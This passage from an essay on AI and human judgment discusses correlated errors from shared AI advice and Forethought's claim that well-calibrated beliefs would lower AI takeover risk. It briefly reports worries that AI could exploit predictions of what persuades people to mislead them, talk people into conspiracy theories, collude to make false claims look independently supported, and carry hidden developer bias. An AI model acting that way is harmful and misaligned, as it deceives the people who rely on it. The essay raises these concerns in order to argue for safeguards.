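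If the evidence justified a credence of 70%, a course that cured Carla's overconfidence would have made her belief better justified, but the group would have missed a better treatment. This can happen, but it is a poor reason to leave people overconfident, because most stubborn people are stubborn about the wrong thing. Carla also doesn't have to believe in the new treatment to test it. The doctors could agree to give the new treatment to a random half of their patients, or a funder could pay someone to keep working on the less popular option.

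Giving everyone the same enhancement is riskier, because it can make their errors coincide. Suppose the 101 voters, each right 60% of the time, all start adopting the answers of a single AI system that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, down from about 98%. Danaher expected enhancement to make voters more independent by giving them more confidence in their own abilities and making them less susceptible to emotional appeals. A shared AI would make them less independent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* raises a similar concern about systems with overlapping training data, which could lead people to frame problems and judge evidence in the same way. Using varied tools would reduce the danger, and so would asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

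### The transition to advanced AI

Forethought argues that better judgment will be especially valuable while people are deciding what to do about advanced AI. Its 2024 essay on AI and epistemics notes that hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so either outcome would probably be an "unforced error" that people made by misjudging the risk. The essay's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people could be expected to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

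Forethought also gives reasons to start early. People who reason well are better at recognising which tools will improve their reasoning further, so both early gains and early mistakes can compound. People may also be more willing to commit to a method before they know its conclusions. For example, a minister may agree to publish an AI system's forecasts if she expects them to support her policy, but she is much less likely to agree once she knows they will embarrass her.

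The tools proposed in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) include one that would answer anyone's questions about the future as well as a top human forecaster could, and one that would let people explore the likely consequences of a decision before making it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, accepts that the problems might still prove too hard, but hopes that people would at least understand what they were facing.

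The argument probably overstates what accurate beliefs can do. Two companies might both know that rushing is dangerous and rush anyway, because each expects the other to. Better forecasts wouldn't remove that incentive, though they might make it easier for the companies to agree on how to stop rushing. This is one reason the 2026 sketches cover coordination as well as reasoning.

A more troubling reply is that tools that improve people's judgment could also be used to corrupt it. An AI that can predict which evidence would change someone's mind can use that prediction to mislead them, and experiments have shown that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how AI agents could protect people from deception by pointing out errors in political speeches. It also warns that agents could work together to make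 a false claim appear to have support from many independent sources.

Forethought proposes favouring tools that are better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. It suggests that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful each AI is, and that laws prohibit AIs from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. It is more cautious about banning false statements, because a government could use such a ban against its critics.

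Even a tool that never misled anyone could concentrate power if only a few people had it. A government that could foresee how voters, markets and rivals would react to each of its plans would have a great advantage over an opposition that could not. Forethought wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Danaher gave Hauskeller the same answer, and it has the same weakness here, because the organisations that build the best tools will usually have them first.

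Those organisations could also build in a bias that users wouldn't notice. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this worry, the reply was that developers would partly find out as they went along and could correct the problems they found. Forethought's 2024 essay offers a stronger suggestion, that groups with opposing politics train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers converge. Agreement would be reassuring, as long as the AIs had not all learned from the same data.
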